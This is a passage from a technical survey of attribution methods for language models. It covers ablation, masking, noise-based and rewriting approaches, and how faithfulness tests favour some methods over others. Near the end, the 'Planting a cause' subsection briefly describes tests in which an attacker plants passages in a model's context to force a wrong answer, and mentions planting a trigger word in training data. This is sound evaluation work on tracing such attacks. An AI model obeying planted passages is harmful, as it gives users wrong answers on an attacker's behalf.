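Ablation removes information from a text, but it can also make the text unlike anything in the model's training data, and either effect could cause a change in the target score. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) give an example from a sentiment classifier for film reviews. They deleted the words of a phrase one at a time, starting with those that had the highest integrated gradients scores.

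| Remaining text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| The beautiful images and solemn words | 99.1% |
| The images and solemn words | 98.6% |
| The and solemn words | 96.4% |
| The and words | 88.0% |
| and words | 94.2% |
| words | 94.6% |

The first three deletions lower the probability, as they should if those words carry the praise. Deleting "The" then raises it again, and the classifier gives the single word "words" a 94.6% probability of being positive. That word contains no praise, so the probability only reflects how this classifier treats a fragment. The same behaviour can affect any attribution score computed from fragments.

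### Ways to remove a source

Every way of removing a source keeps some properties of the text and damages others.

| Way of removing | What it keeps | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Real words only | Length, later positions and often grammar |
| Mask token or other filler | Length and positions | Grammar, and the model may not read the filler as a gap |
| Zero embedding | Length and positions | The input itself, since no word has this embedding |
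| Blocked attention | Length and positions | The usual division of attention, and often grammar |
| Plausible replacement | Grammar and usually length | Meaning, because new words bring new information |

How much deletion damages the text depends on the size of the source. Deleting a sentence from a document usually leaves ordinary prose, though a later "she" may lose the name it refers to, while deleting a word from a sentence often makes it ungrammatical. According to *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, many programs insert a filler instead to keep the length or tokenization stable. There is no standard filler. For their faithfulness tests, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses the padding token and *DMDIntel* (2026) uses whitespace. Padding normally fills out short texts in a batch, and training software usually masks it, so the model may never have learned what it means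 in the middle of a question.

A position whose embedding is set to zero still takes part in the computation. In an attention head without bias terms, a zero vector gets a raw attention score of 0, which can be higher than the scores of real words. If the only other position has a raw score of −2, the zeroed position gets 88% of the attention. Its value vector is zero, so the head's output shrinks to 12% of what it would be without that position. The zeroed position also receives information from earlier words, so it is no longer zero after the first layer.

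Blocking attention to a source can amount to deleting it. If no other position can attend to the source in any layer, nothing from the source can reach the output, and the model processes the remaining words with a gap in their position numbers. If only the response is blocked from attending to the source, information can still reach the response through the words in between.

Replacement text avoids these problems but changes what the score measures. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) uses a prompt that mentions an arrival in Tennessee and ends just before the name of the narrator's favourite city, which the model predicts to be Nashville. If we replace "Tennessee" with "Texas", Nashville becomes less likely both because the clue is gone and because "Texas" makes Austin more likely. The score then measures the contrast between Tennessee and Texas, and another replacement would give a different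 score.

### Evidence from older classifiers

Crothers and colleagues studied BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that read text in both directions. They used eight classifiers, one for each model on each of four tasks, and replaced words with the unknown-word token until the predicted class changed. In the task of recognising toxic Wikipedia comments, the two models performed about equally well on unaltered comments, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 90.3 for BERT and 90.7 for RoBERTa. But under masking, the prediction never changed on 9% of comments for BERT and 86% for RoBERTa.

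About 91% of the comments in this dataset are harmless, and blanking out words seldom makes a harmless comment toxic. RoBERTa's stable predictions are therefore mostly correct. BERT changed its prediction on 91% of comments, so in most cases it must have labelled a harmless comment as toxic after words were blanked out. The unfamiliar form of the input is a more plausible explanation for this than the missing information.

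Averages can hide such differences. Crothers and colleagues state that they had to mask an average of 88.2% of a comment to change RoBERTa's prediction and 69.6% to change BERT's. These averages count a comment as 100% if its prediction never changes. Without those comments, the averages work out to about 16% for RoBERTa and 67% for BERT, so RoBERTa's becomes the lower of the two.

To see how masking affects the models internally, the researchers averaged each text's hidden states in the second-last layer into one vector. As they masked more words, the average vector for each dataset moved further from that of the original texts, and the vectors became more uniform. For film reviews, which had 12 tokens on average, masking two words was enough to separate the altered texts from the originals on a two-dimensional map. Wikipedia comments had 97 tokens on average, and their vectors moved less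 with each masked word. Such maps distort distances, and an unusual hidden state may not produce a wrong output. But on the Wikipedia comments, the hidden states moved less in RoBERTa than in BERT, which fits RoBERTa's steadier predictions.

Crothers and colleagues also compare masking with an adversarial attack, a small change to the input that makes a model give a wrong answer without changing the right one. In one example, a classifier labeled a headline about a recall vote in Venezuela as world news. An attack program changed "vote" to "election", and the label changed to business news. Masking "vote" had the same effect. If the headline is still world news without that word, a model that keeps its original label is better, but a test that gives higher scores for larger changes would score it lower. The researchers accept such tests for comparing explanations of one model, but not for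 ranking models by interpretability.

### A test on a decoder

BERT and RoBERTa saw mask tokens during pretraining, but most current language models are decoders, which learn to predict the next token from intact text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested how unusual altered film-review sentences are to one such model, Gemma-2b. They used the instruction-tuned version and one they had fine-tuned to classify the reviews. They counted an altered sentence as out-of-distribution if its probability under the model was lower than that of 99% of the original sentences. By this definition, about 1% of the original sentences would also be out-of-distribution.

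Three attribution methods chose which words to alter, and the ranges below cover all three.

| Alteration | Instruction-tuned model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible replacement | 1.3–10.9% | 0.4–2.0% |
| Deletion | 19.9–81.4% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Attention set to zero | 62.6–80.9% | 0–0.1% |
| Mask token | 93.3–98.5% | 0–0.5% |
| Unknown-word token | 97.3–99.8% | 0.6–1.8% |

For the instruction-tuned model, fillers were much worse than deletion, although programs often use them to make the altered text more regular. With deletion, the share ranged from 19.9% for words selected by gradient length to 81.4% for words selected by Kernel SHAP, so how strange the input is also depends on which words a method selects.

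The low figures for the fine-tuned model are less reassuring than they look, because fine-tuning for classification may have made the model worse at predicting ordinary reviews. It would then find even the original sentences improbable, and hardly any altered sentence could exceed the threshold. The test also measures only how improbable a sentence is, not whether that improbability changes the model's answer.

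Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh fine-tuned language models to produce the plausible replacements, filling gaps so that the sentence would fit a different label. The resulting sentences are natural but deliberately differ in meaning. Gemma-2b is also a small model from 2024, and the test used single sentences with missing words. Removing one sentence from a long document should cause far less disruption.

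### Replacing words with likely alternatives

ReAGent uses natural replacements to calculate attribution scores. To explain why a model predicted a particular next token, it repeats these steps:

1. Choose 30% of the prompt's tokens at random and replace them with tokens that RoBERTa predicts.
2. Measure the fall $\Delta p$ in the probability of the original next token.
3. Add $\log\frac{1+\Delta p}{1-\Delta p}$ to the running score of every replaced token and subtract it from the score of every other token.
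4. Replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores. Stop if the original next token is still among the model's top three predictions.

For example, if the probability falls by 0.4, the score of each replaced token rises by 0.85 and the score of every other token falls by 0.85. Over many rounds, the tokens that matter end up with the highest scores. A softmax then turns the scores into shares, and Zhao and Shan average the shares over three runs.

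The ReAGent paper compared its method with seven others on six GPT and OPT models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. The three tasks were completing a sentence with a related word, answering a question about a short story, and continuing a biography. When the results were averaged over tasks or models, ReAGent came first in 17 of 18 comparisons. The seven other methods did not include leave-one-out, so the results do not show that natural replacements work better than masking one word at a time.

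A further experiment by Zhao and Shan casts doubt on the reason for ReAGent's success. They replaced tokens with random ones instead of RoBERTa's suggestions, which generally produces nonsense. Random replacement scored higher in all six models on one of their two faithfulness measures, and in four on the other. It took 9 to 35 times as many steps, so its scores rested on more measurements. The faithfulness measures also set random parts of the input embeddings to zero, so they may favour a method that works with damaged inputs. The experiment does support natural replacements on practical grounds, because the method finishes sooner with them.

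ReAGent still takes a lot of computation for short prompts. With RoBERTa's suggestions, it took 108 to 364 steps on average, depending on the model, and it needs three runs. The prompts averaged 35 to 50 tokens, and leave-one-out would take at most about 51 forward passes for prompts of that length.

### Adding only a little noise

*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) leaves every word in place and adds random noise to its embedding. For each token, it searches for the largest amount of noise that leaves the model's predicted next token unchanged. It then adds the smallest of these amounts, $k_{\min}$, to one token at a time and records the fall in the probability of the original prediction. The search takes ten steps per token and the scoring uses ten noise vectors, so Noiser needs at least 20 forward passes per token, compared with one for leave-one-out.

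An altered input can be abnormal even if the model's prediction stays the same. The film-review classifier at the start of this section kept its prediction until only the word "words" was left. Similarly, an embedding with added noise doesn't match any real token, even if it is close to one.

Adding small noise has the same main weakness as using gradients, because the effect of a small disturbance may not predict the effect of removing the word. Noise vectors are equally likely to point in opposite directions, so the effect of the slope of the model's output tends to cancel out in the average. The average then mostly reflects curvature and chance variation from using only ten vectors.

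Ghasemi Madani and colleagues tested Noiser on six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and on three tasks: short factual prompts, sentence completions that depend on an earlier word, and biographies. Noiser had the highest faithfulness score for every model and task. The table gives the averages on a logarithmic scale, where 0 is the score of a random ranking.

| Task | Noiser | Best other method |
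|---|---|---|
| Factual prompts | 1.81 | 0.59 (gradient times input) |
| Sentence completion | 5.07 | 3.01 (occlusion) |
| Biographies | 5.58 | 3.67 (occlusion) |

Noiser avoids inputs unlike the training data when it computes attribution scores, but the faithfulness test again uses such inputs, because it sets random parts of the embeddings to zero.

A different test gave a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, the highest-scoring half of the words in each factual prompt and asked it to supply the missing word. Llama succeeded on 45% of prompts when given the words Noiser scored highest, and on 51% when given the words occlusion scored highest. This contradicts the paper's claim that Noiser is also consistently best on this kind of test, although Noiser did concentrate more of its total score on the selected words when Llama succeeded. The test avoids running the original model on fragments, but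 it shows which words are informative to another model rather than which words the original model used.

The amount of noise matters, but the search for $k_{\min}$ may be unnecessary. On the factual prompts, noise at $k_{\min}$ scored 1.81 on average, while noise without a limit scored 1.09. A fixed rule that scales the noise vectors to a length of about 1 scored 1.72. This rule did better than $k_{\min}$ on both Gemma models and would save at least half of the forward passes.

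### Training a model to accept masks

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) fine-tune the model on masked text so that masked inputs resemble its training data. They leave half of the examples in each batch intact. For each of the others, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random.

Two sizes of RoBERTa, fine-tuned with masked inputs on 16 classification datasets, showed no overall loss of performance on unmasked text. Training needed up to about twice as many passes through the data, and the larger model sometimes failed to learn two synthetic reasoning tasks. The masks are necessary during training, as a test with every token masked shows. Only the length of the text is left, so a sensible classifier should do at least as well as one that always picks the most common class. Models with ordinary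 fine-tuning did worse than that, while the mask-trained models reached this level.

Training with random masks might not prepare a model for the loss of a text's most important words. Madsen and colleagues therefore used a statistical test to compare the hidden states for texts masked according to each attribution method with those for randomly masked validation texts. Only the mask-trained models passed consistently, with a few exceptions when every token was masked.

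After mask training, masking-based attribution did well. In one test, Madsen and colleagues masked words in order of their attribution scores and measured how much further accuracy fell than under random masking, averaged over the whole process. On film reviews, the difference was 51.6 points for leave-one-out, 31.8 for integrated gradients and 12.2 for gradient length. On one of the reasoning tasks, leave-one-out and integrated gradients tied at about 40. The test favours leave-one-out because both use masking. The researchers did not run it on models with ordinary fine-tuning because they regard masking as invalid there, so the results cannot show how much mask training improved the explanations.

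This remedy also means explaining a new model, which is fine if people will use the mask-trained classifier itself. But if the new model is a fine-tuned copy of an existing language model, explaining the copy may reveal little about the original. For models that follow instructions, Madsen and colleagues suggest stating in the prompt that some of the text has been redacted, which would take less compute. Their experiments cover only masked language models, so they do not show whether this works.

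### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a report that the company Guide Labs published in August 2026, calls its two conditions for faithfulness agreement and validity. They apply to a particular model, a family of interventions, such as masking any one token, and a tolerance $\xi$:

- *Agreement*: for every intervention in the family, $|\Delta\ell-\widehat{\Delta\ell}|\le\xi$, where $\Delta\ell$ is the measured change in the output logit and $\widehat{\Delta\ell}$ the change that the scores imply.
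- *Validity*: the model's training included such interventions or explicitly prepared the model for them.

A faithfulness claim needs to specify which interventions it covers. Leave-one-out scores exactly match the effects of deleting one source, because they are those measured effects. They can fail to predict the effect of deleting two sources, as in the earlier example about Alice, Bob and Charlie.

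Guide Labs built Steerling-8B to meet the validity condition. It is a diffusion language model, trained to reconstruct text in which a random share of the tokens is masked. It therefore learns that a mask token means there is no information at that position. The company reports average benchmark results within about 10% of those of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Because the models differ in training compute, the comparison does not isolate how much the special training reduces performance.

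The report does not show that Steerling's input scores agree with the effects of masking input tokens. Its four interpretability metrics concern the human-readable concepts inside the model. A test of agreement would mask input tokens and compare the measured changes in the logit with the changes the scores predict.

Some uses of attribution do not require a model to have been trained on the same kind of alteration. A standard language model's training data includes many incomplete documents, quotations without context and badly copied web pages, so the model may respond sensibly to a text with one missing sentence even if its developers never trained it on deliberate deletions. Training on masked inputs, however, does not guarantee that a model will respond well to every pattern of masking.

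### Do perturbation-free methods escape?

Methods that only read attention weights don't measure the effect of removing parts of the input, so they never run the model on altered inputs that may be unlike its training data. Checking their attributions against the effects of removal requires altering the input.

A plain gradient is computed on the intact text, but it describes only the effect of very small changes. Guide Labs argues that it predicts the effect of removing part of the text only if the model is close to linear all the way from the original input to the altered one, which ordinary training does not encourage and a user may be unable to check. The gradient also covers directions in embedding space that lead to no real word. Training does little to make the model behave sensibly in those directions, so even a method that uses only the original input can depend on untrained behaviour.

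Integrated gradients runs the model on altered inputs, and its baseline affects both how unlike the training data those inputs are and the attribution scores themselves. Suppose the target score is $x_1+x_2$, where each word's embedding is a single number, with $x_1=3$ and $x_2=1$. A baseline of 0 for both words gives them attribution scores of 3 and 1. A baseline of 2 gives 1 and −1, so the second word seems to lower the target score. Any word whose embedding equals the baseline gets an attribution score of zero, however important it is.

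The all-zero baseline also causes a problem in models that normalize each vector before the first attention block. Multiplying an embedding by 0.01 hardly changes its normalized version, so almost as soon as the path leaves zero, this block receives nearly the same input as it does at the end of the path. Much of the change in the output can therefore happen close to the baseline, where a sum over only a few points misses it.

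This may help to explain a poor result in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, who used a zero baseline and only five points on the path. They measured what share of a review's tokens had to be open to rewriting before the fine-tuned Gemma model changed its prediction, up to a limit of 50%. A lower share indicates better attribution. On one set of film reviews, integrated gradients needed 44–46%, about the same as a random ranking, while gradient length needed 32–35%. They did not vary the baseline or the number of points, so it is unclear which was responsible.

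For Steerling-8B, Guide Labs replaces the zero baseline with the embedding of the mask token, so the path starts from a state that occurred in training. All the points between the ends of the path are blends of the mask embedding and a real token's embedding. During training, each position contained either a mask or a real token, never a blend, so the company's claim that the whole path consists of trained states is too strong.

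### When removal is the question

The objection to strange inputs is much weaker when someone intends to remove the source. Suppose a search system gives a language model five documents, and its operator wants to know how an answer would change without the third. Running the model on the other four documents tests this directly. If part of the change comes from an awkward gap or a new order, the operator's system would show the same effect. The altered prompt is also fairly ordinary, since such systems often supply different numbers of documents.

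The ablation still has to match the input the system would produce without the removed document. If the system always supplies five documents, removing the third brings in the sixth-ranked document, so the test should include it. If the system numbers its documents, the test should also renumber them.

Deleting single words rarely produces text that a user plans to use. Someone who asks why a classifier rated "The beautiful images and solemn words" positively wants to learn how the model used each word in the complete phrase, so the score for a fragment such as "The and words" is only indirect evidence. A control can strengthen that evidence by removing words of similar length and grammatical role that should not matter and measuring how much the target score changes. If the score falls just as much, the original effect may have come from the damage to the sentence.

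## How faithfulness is tested and what the tests favour

Most faithfulness tests remove some of the sources and check whether the target score changes as the attribution scores imply. The tests differ in which sources they remove and in whether they use only the ranking of the attribution scores or also their sizes.

### Tests that remove sources

Let $T_k$ be the $k$ sources with the highest attribution scores. As before, $N$ is the full set of sources and $v(S)$ is the target score when only the sources in $S$ remain. *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in the target score when the top $k$ sources are missing, and *sufficiency* is the fall when only those $k$ remain:

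$$\mathrm{comp}_k=v(N)-v(N\setminus T_k),\qquad \mathrm{suff}_k=v(N)-v(T_k).$$

A good attribution has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues introduced both measures in 2020 for classifiers, using the predicted class's probability as the target score. The *top-k drop*, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues used to evaluate ContextCite, is comprehensiveness on the log-probability scale.

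A *deletion curve* covers many values of $k$. The test removes the sources one at a time, starting with the highest attribution score, and plots the target score after each step. If the ranking is good, the curve falls early and the area under it is small. Many papers instead report the average drop over the steps, called the area over the perturbation curve, where higher is better. An insertion curve starts from an empty input and adds the sources in the same order.

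The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) also takes account of the sizes of the attribution scores. The test draws random sets of sources $S_1,\dots,S_m$, measures $v(S_j)$ for each, and predicts it by adding up the attribution scores $s_i$ of the sources that remain. The LDS is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the measured and the predicted values:

$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho\Bigl(\bigl(v(S_j)\bigr)_{j=1}^{m},\ \Bigl(\sum_{i\in S_j}s_i\Bigr)_{j=1}^{m}\Bigr).$$

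*Infidelity* is stricter, because it takes the average squared difference between the measured drop and the drop that the scores predict.

Suppose a response has a log-probability of −1 with all three sources present, −3 without source 1, −2 without source 2 and −6 without both. Source 3 never has any effect. Method A gives sources 1, 2 and 3 their leave-one-out scores of 2, 1 and 0, and method B gives them 1, 2 and 0. The tests for LDS and infidelity use four ablations, which remove source 3, source 2, source 1, and sources 1 and 2 together.

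| Test | Method A | Method B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, $k=1$ | 2 | 1 | Higher |
| Comprehensiveness, $k=2$ | 5 | 5 | Higher |
| Sufficiency, $k=1$ | 1 | 2 | Lower |
| Average drop over three deletions | 4 | 3.67 | Higher |
| LDS | 1 | 0.8 | Higher |
| Infidelity | 1 | 1.5 | Lower |

At $k=2$, both methods select the same two sources, so their comprehensiveness is the same. Method A gets a perfect LDS even though it predicts a drop of 3 when sources 1 and 2 are removed and the real drop is 5. This is because the LDS measures only whether larger predicted effects go with larger measured ones. Doubling all of a method's scores would change its infidelity but nothing else in the table. Attention weights are shares of a total and have no natural unit, so they can do well on the LDS but need rescaling before an infidelity test makes sense.

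### Measuring removal by removing

These tests measure the effect of removing sources, which perturbation-based methods also measure to compute their scores. For $k=1$, no method can score higher than leave-one-out on a comprehensiveness test that removes text in the same way, because leave-one-out by definition ranks first the source whose removal lowers the target score most.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) extend this argument to whole deletion and insertion curves. They compare several methods with Value Zeroing, a perturbation-based method that zeroes one token's representation at a time. They say Value Zeroing should in theory be the upper bound if the test scores the change in probability, but that is true only of the first deletion. When two sources repeat the same information, leave-one-out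 may rank an irrelevant source above both, whereas Shapley values put both at the top.

In Huang and Chan's own deletion test, which counts how often the predicted class changes, Value Zeroing had a small advantage at most. It came first on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 0.286 against 0.276 for the last layer's attention weights, but attention scored higher on Mistral-7B-Instruct, with 0.302 against 0.283. ReAGent, also perturbation-based, scored 0.237 and 0.233 on the two models, about the same as random scores (0.231 and 0.238), though Huang and Chan ran it with at most 32 steps to save time. Deletion tests favour methods that remove sources in the same way and in the same combinations as the test, rather than perturbation-based methods in general.

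This also applies among perturbation-based methods. An LDS test whose ablations keep about half of the sentences suits ContextCite better than it suits leave-one-out, because ContextCite learns from such ablations.

Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, looked for a test that doesn't remove any words from the input. They fine-tuned two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They gave the models the same sentence pairs in English, Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. A program matched each English word with its translation, and the test score was the rank correlation between the attribution scores of the matched words. The table compares this score with comprehensiveness, averaged over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

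| Method | Agreement across translations | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, length | 0.720 | 0.315 |
| Size of hidden activations | 0.697 | 0.311 |
| Integrated gradients, length | 0.610 | 0.310 |
| Gradient length | 0.566 | 0.316 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.228 | 0.291 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 0.188 | 0.304 |
| Occlusion | 0.148 | 0.290 |
| Gradient times input, signed | 0.059 | 0.295 |
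| LIME | 0.042 | 0.297 |

Zaman and Belinkov conclude that removal-based tests unjustifiably favour perturbation methods, because these methods look much worse when nothing is removed. The table is at least as consistent with scores depending on whether a method reports the direction of an effect or only its size. The top four methods report only size, and the five below them also report direction. Among those five, sampled Shapley values agree best across translations, ahead of both gradient methods. The second-best method overall uses the activations of a hidden layer and does not use the prediction, so a method can do well on this test without explaining the output. The perturbation methods are also not ahead on comprehensiveness, which is a removal-based test.

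A more basic reply to the charge of circularity is that people often want to know exactly what removal does, as the search-system operator in the previous section does. Leave-one-out is the reference here, and the operator can use a comprehensiveness or LDS result to judge how well a method that needs less compute approximates it. Anyone reporting such a result has to state which sources the test removed together, how it removed them and on what scale it measured the change. The result does not show what steps the model took internally, as the earlier example of a date that appears twice in a document illustrates.

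A faithfulness test can miss errors that it shares with the attribution method. If a model reacts oddly to a mask token in a certain position, occlusion with mask tokens gives that position a high score, and a deletion test with mask tokens confirms it. A test that removes the token outright or replaces it with a natural alternative would expose the error, unless the model reacts to that change in the same way.

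### Four metrics on seven prompts

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* introduces a method that replaces a prompt token with every token in the vocabulary. If $x$ is the prompt, $r$ the response, and $x_{j\to t}$ the prompt with token $t$ in position $j$, the score is

$$A_j=\log\frac{p(r\mid x)}{\sum_t q_j(t)\,p(r\mid x_{j\to t})},$$

where $q_j(t)$ is the probability of finding $t$ in that position given the rest of the prompt. A language model gives probabilities only for the next token, so the method applies Bayes' rule to obtain $q_j$. A negative score means that the response would on average be more probable if the model did not know which token stood there.

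The evaluation compared this score with gradient times input, a gradient version of SHAP, LIME, occlusion and ReAGent on six models with 0.14 to 1.7 billion parameters. The metrics were infidelity, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a normalized area over the deletion curve. In most cases, the new score was better than the other methods or close to them.

The comparison uses only seven prompts, so a single odd one, such as the question asking in what year Albert Einstein visited Mars, can change the result for a model. The deletion test also replaced tokens instead of removing them, which resembles how the new method computes its scores. ReAGent did not run on the Llama model. Using several metrics is good practice, but these four all alter the input and measure the change, so their agreement is less informative than agreement between independent tests.

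### Soft perturbation and the number of words kept

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency treat all of the top $k$ tokens alike. If two methods both rank "like" and "movie" as the top two words of a review, they get the same result, even if one scores "like" far higher and the other scores the two about equally. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, therefore proposed removing part of each token's embedding, with the amount depending on the token's score. They scale the scores to between 0 and 1 and use each one as a probability. For a token with a score of 0.7, the sufficiency test keeps each number in its embedding with probability 0.7 and sets the rest to zero. The comprehensiveness test keeps each number with probability 0.3.

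Zhao and Shan adapted the two metrics to text generation. They measure the change in the output with the Hellinger distance $H$, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let $P$ be the distribution of the next token for the intact input, $P_{\text{keep}}$ and $P_{\text{remove}}$ the distributions for the two damaged inputs, and $P_0$ the distribution when every embedding is zero. The metrics are

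$$\text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max\bigl(0,\,H(P,P_0)-H(P,P_{\text{keep}})\bigr)}{H(P,P_0)},\qquad \text{Soft-NC}=\frac{H(P,P_{\text{remove}})}{H(P,P_0)}.$$

Higher is better for both. NS stands for normalized sufficiency and NC for normalized comprehensiveness.

Zhao and Aletras tested the original versions by checking how often a metric scored a real attribution above a random one. Over four classification tasks and five attribution methods, the rate was 0.529 for Soft-NC against 0.394 for the ordinary version, and 0.462 for Soft-NS against 0.349. The soft metrics did better, but random choice would score 0.5. Ties may explain part of the low rates, since they count against the metric and the formulas can produce them by turning every negative change into zero.

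Huang and Chan found a flaw in the soft metrics. The expected number of tokens that Soft-NS keeps is the sum of the attribution scores, so larger scores keep more of the text and the model's output stays closer to the original. If a method gave every token a score of 1, Soft-NS would keep the whole text and Soft-NC would remove all of it. This useless attribution would get a perfect 1 on Soft-NS and 1 on Soft-NC, far more than any real method in their test.

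Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share $\pi$ of the tokens. It raises each score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals $\pi$:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi .$$

For example, the scores 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01 have an average of 0.25. With $\alpha=1/2$, they become 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.4, and their order stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. In their version, one random draw decides whether a whole token is kept or set to zero, so tokens are no longer partially damaged.

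The table gives the results for long film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the last two columns, only the rankings are comparable, because the corrected metric has a different scale. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own perturbation-free method, which combines attention, value vectors and gradients.

| Method | Expected tokens kept | Soft-NS | Corrected Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
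| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Gradient length | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Attention, last layer | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

On the original Soft-NS, random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM. After the correction, they came last, and the two methods that had ranked lowest took the top two places. The original ranking largely followed the number of tokens kept, so earlier Soft-NS results, including those for ReAGent and Noiser, need rechecking. The evidence against the original Soft-NC is weaker, because random scores removed the most text on that test but got only 0.005 and ranked in the middle.

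The corrected metrics do not produce a clear winner. Averaged over five datasets, no method leads on Soft-NS for both models. Grad-ELLM has the highest average on Soft-NC for both, with 0.919 on Llama and 0.520 on Mistral. Its lead on Llama comes from BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, where it scored 2.398. A value above 1 means the damaged text changed the output more than a blank input did, and dividing by the blank input's small effect inflates the score. Without BoolQ, Value Zeroing and attention have the highest averages on Llama, at about 0.57, and Grad-ELLM has 0.55. On Mistral, random scores reach 0.499, better than gradient length and gradient times input.

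Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers that Grad-ELLM uses separately for each model and dataset, based on its results on these same metrics, while the competing methods mostly ran with default settings. When the test held the attention weights fixed at their values for the intact text, so that only the content of the damaged tokens changed, Grad-ELLM fell from first to seventh of nine on Soft-NC for Llama. Most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. The correction removes one source of unfairness, but the test still has the problems caused by setting embeddings to zero.

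### Rewriting the important words

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh use the gap-filling models described earlier, which they call editors, to replace the important words with natural text that points to a different answer. The editors' training examples have 5% to 50% of their tokens masked, followed by the label and the original text. The test then works as follows:

1. The model under study classifies a text, and an attribution method ranks the tokens. The ranking is contrastive, which means that it explains why the model preferred its answer to the second most likely one.
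2. The test masks the top 10% of the tokens, and an editor fills the gaps to fit the second answer.
3. If the classification does not change, the test masks another 10% and tries again, up to 50%.

The result is the average share of tokens masked, with failures counted as 50%. A lower share is better. The table gives averages over three editors for the fine-tuned and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2b.

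| Method | Fine-tuned, short reviews (SST-2) | Fine-tuned, long reviews (IMDb) | Instruction-tuned, short reviews | Instruction-tuned, long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 33.5% | 30.6% | 41.2% | 42.8% |
| Erasure (leave-one-out) | 35.2% | 33.3% | 41.1% | 43.2% |
| Gradient times input | 41.0% | 36.3% | 43.2% | 41.6% |
| Kernel SHAP | 45.0% | 43.8% | 43.7% | 43.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 45.1% | 43.4% | 44.7% | 43.5% |
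| Random | 45.0% | 43.2% | 44.6% | 45.8% |

Neither perturbation-based nor perturbation-free methods are more faithful overall. On the fine-tuned model, gradient length and erasure do well, while Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients are close to random. On the instruction-tuned model, the best methods are only about four percentage points better than random. On news articles in four categories, differences are small for both models.

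Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients may have done poorly because of how the researchers made them contrastive. With the other methods, they directly explained the difference between the two answers' scores. With Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, they computed a set of attributions for each answer, scaled each set to length 1 and subtracted the second from the first. Suppose two words have attributions of 3 and 4 for the first answer and 0 and 1 for the second. The plain differences are 3 and 3, so the words matter equally. After scaling, the differences are 0.6 and −0.2, and the second word seems to count against the first answer. The five-point path mentioned earlier may also have hurt integrated gradients.

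The editor affects the result too. If it can rewrite half of a short review, it can often insert new praise or criticism wherever the gaps are, so the choice of gaps matters less. The test also favours methods that find places where a change has a large effect. Gradient length suits this task because it measures sensitivity in any direction, but such a place need not contain the words that led to the original answer.

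This test's more stable rankings are an argument for using it. When Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked the attribution methods for the instruction-tuned model, the three editors gave similar rankings, while deletion, filler tokens and blocked attention gave rankings that correlated poorly. The researchers attribute the poor correlation to the unnatural inputs those alterations create. The editors were trained the same way, though, so some agreement between them is expected. The researchers add that an editor may exploit the model's own shortcuts, that the test takes a lot of computation on long texts, and that they have tried it only on classification.

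### Planting a cause

Another approach is to create cases in which the responsible text is known. In TracLLM's tests, for instance, an attacker plants passages that make a model give a particular wrong answer. The attribution method is then scored on precision, the share of its top-ranked passages that were planted, and recall, the share of planted passages that appear among those top-ranked ones. Computing these scores requires no ablation, so the test does not automatically favour methods that use it.

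Researchers can also plant a predictive feature in the training data. If a nonsense word appears only in positive film reviews, a classifier will probably learn to rely on it. Researchers can confirm this by adding the word to negative reviews and checking whether the classifier now labels them positive. If it does, a faithful attribution method should rank the word first.

Without such a check, a test may wrongly assume that the planted text caused the output. In the earlier ContextCite example, the string was not the cause, since the model also refused to summarize the article without it. A test that treated the string as the right answer would have marked ContextCite's correct result as an error. Checking whether the output changes without the planted text solves this problem but reintroduces ablation into the test.

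Even a confirmed cause may be only part of the explanation. A planted instruction works together with the user's question and perhaps with other passages, so a method that ranks one of those highly is not necessarily wrong. If the attacker plants two copies and the model uses only one, a method must still score both highly to do well on the test. This penalises leave-one-out, which gives low scores to duplicates, and also a method that correctly identifies the copy the model used.

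Planted causes are usually few, strong and different from the surrounding text, so a method that looks for unusual passages could find many of them without measuring any influence on the output. Success on such a test is good evidence that a method can trace similar attacks, but much weaker evidence that it can attribute a summary that draws a little from each of 50 sentences.

### An impossibility theorem

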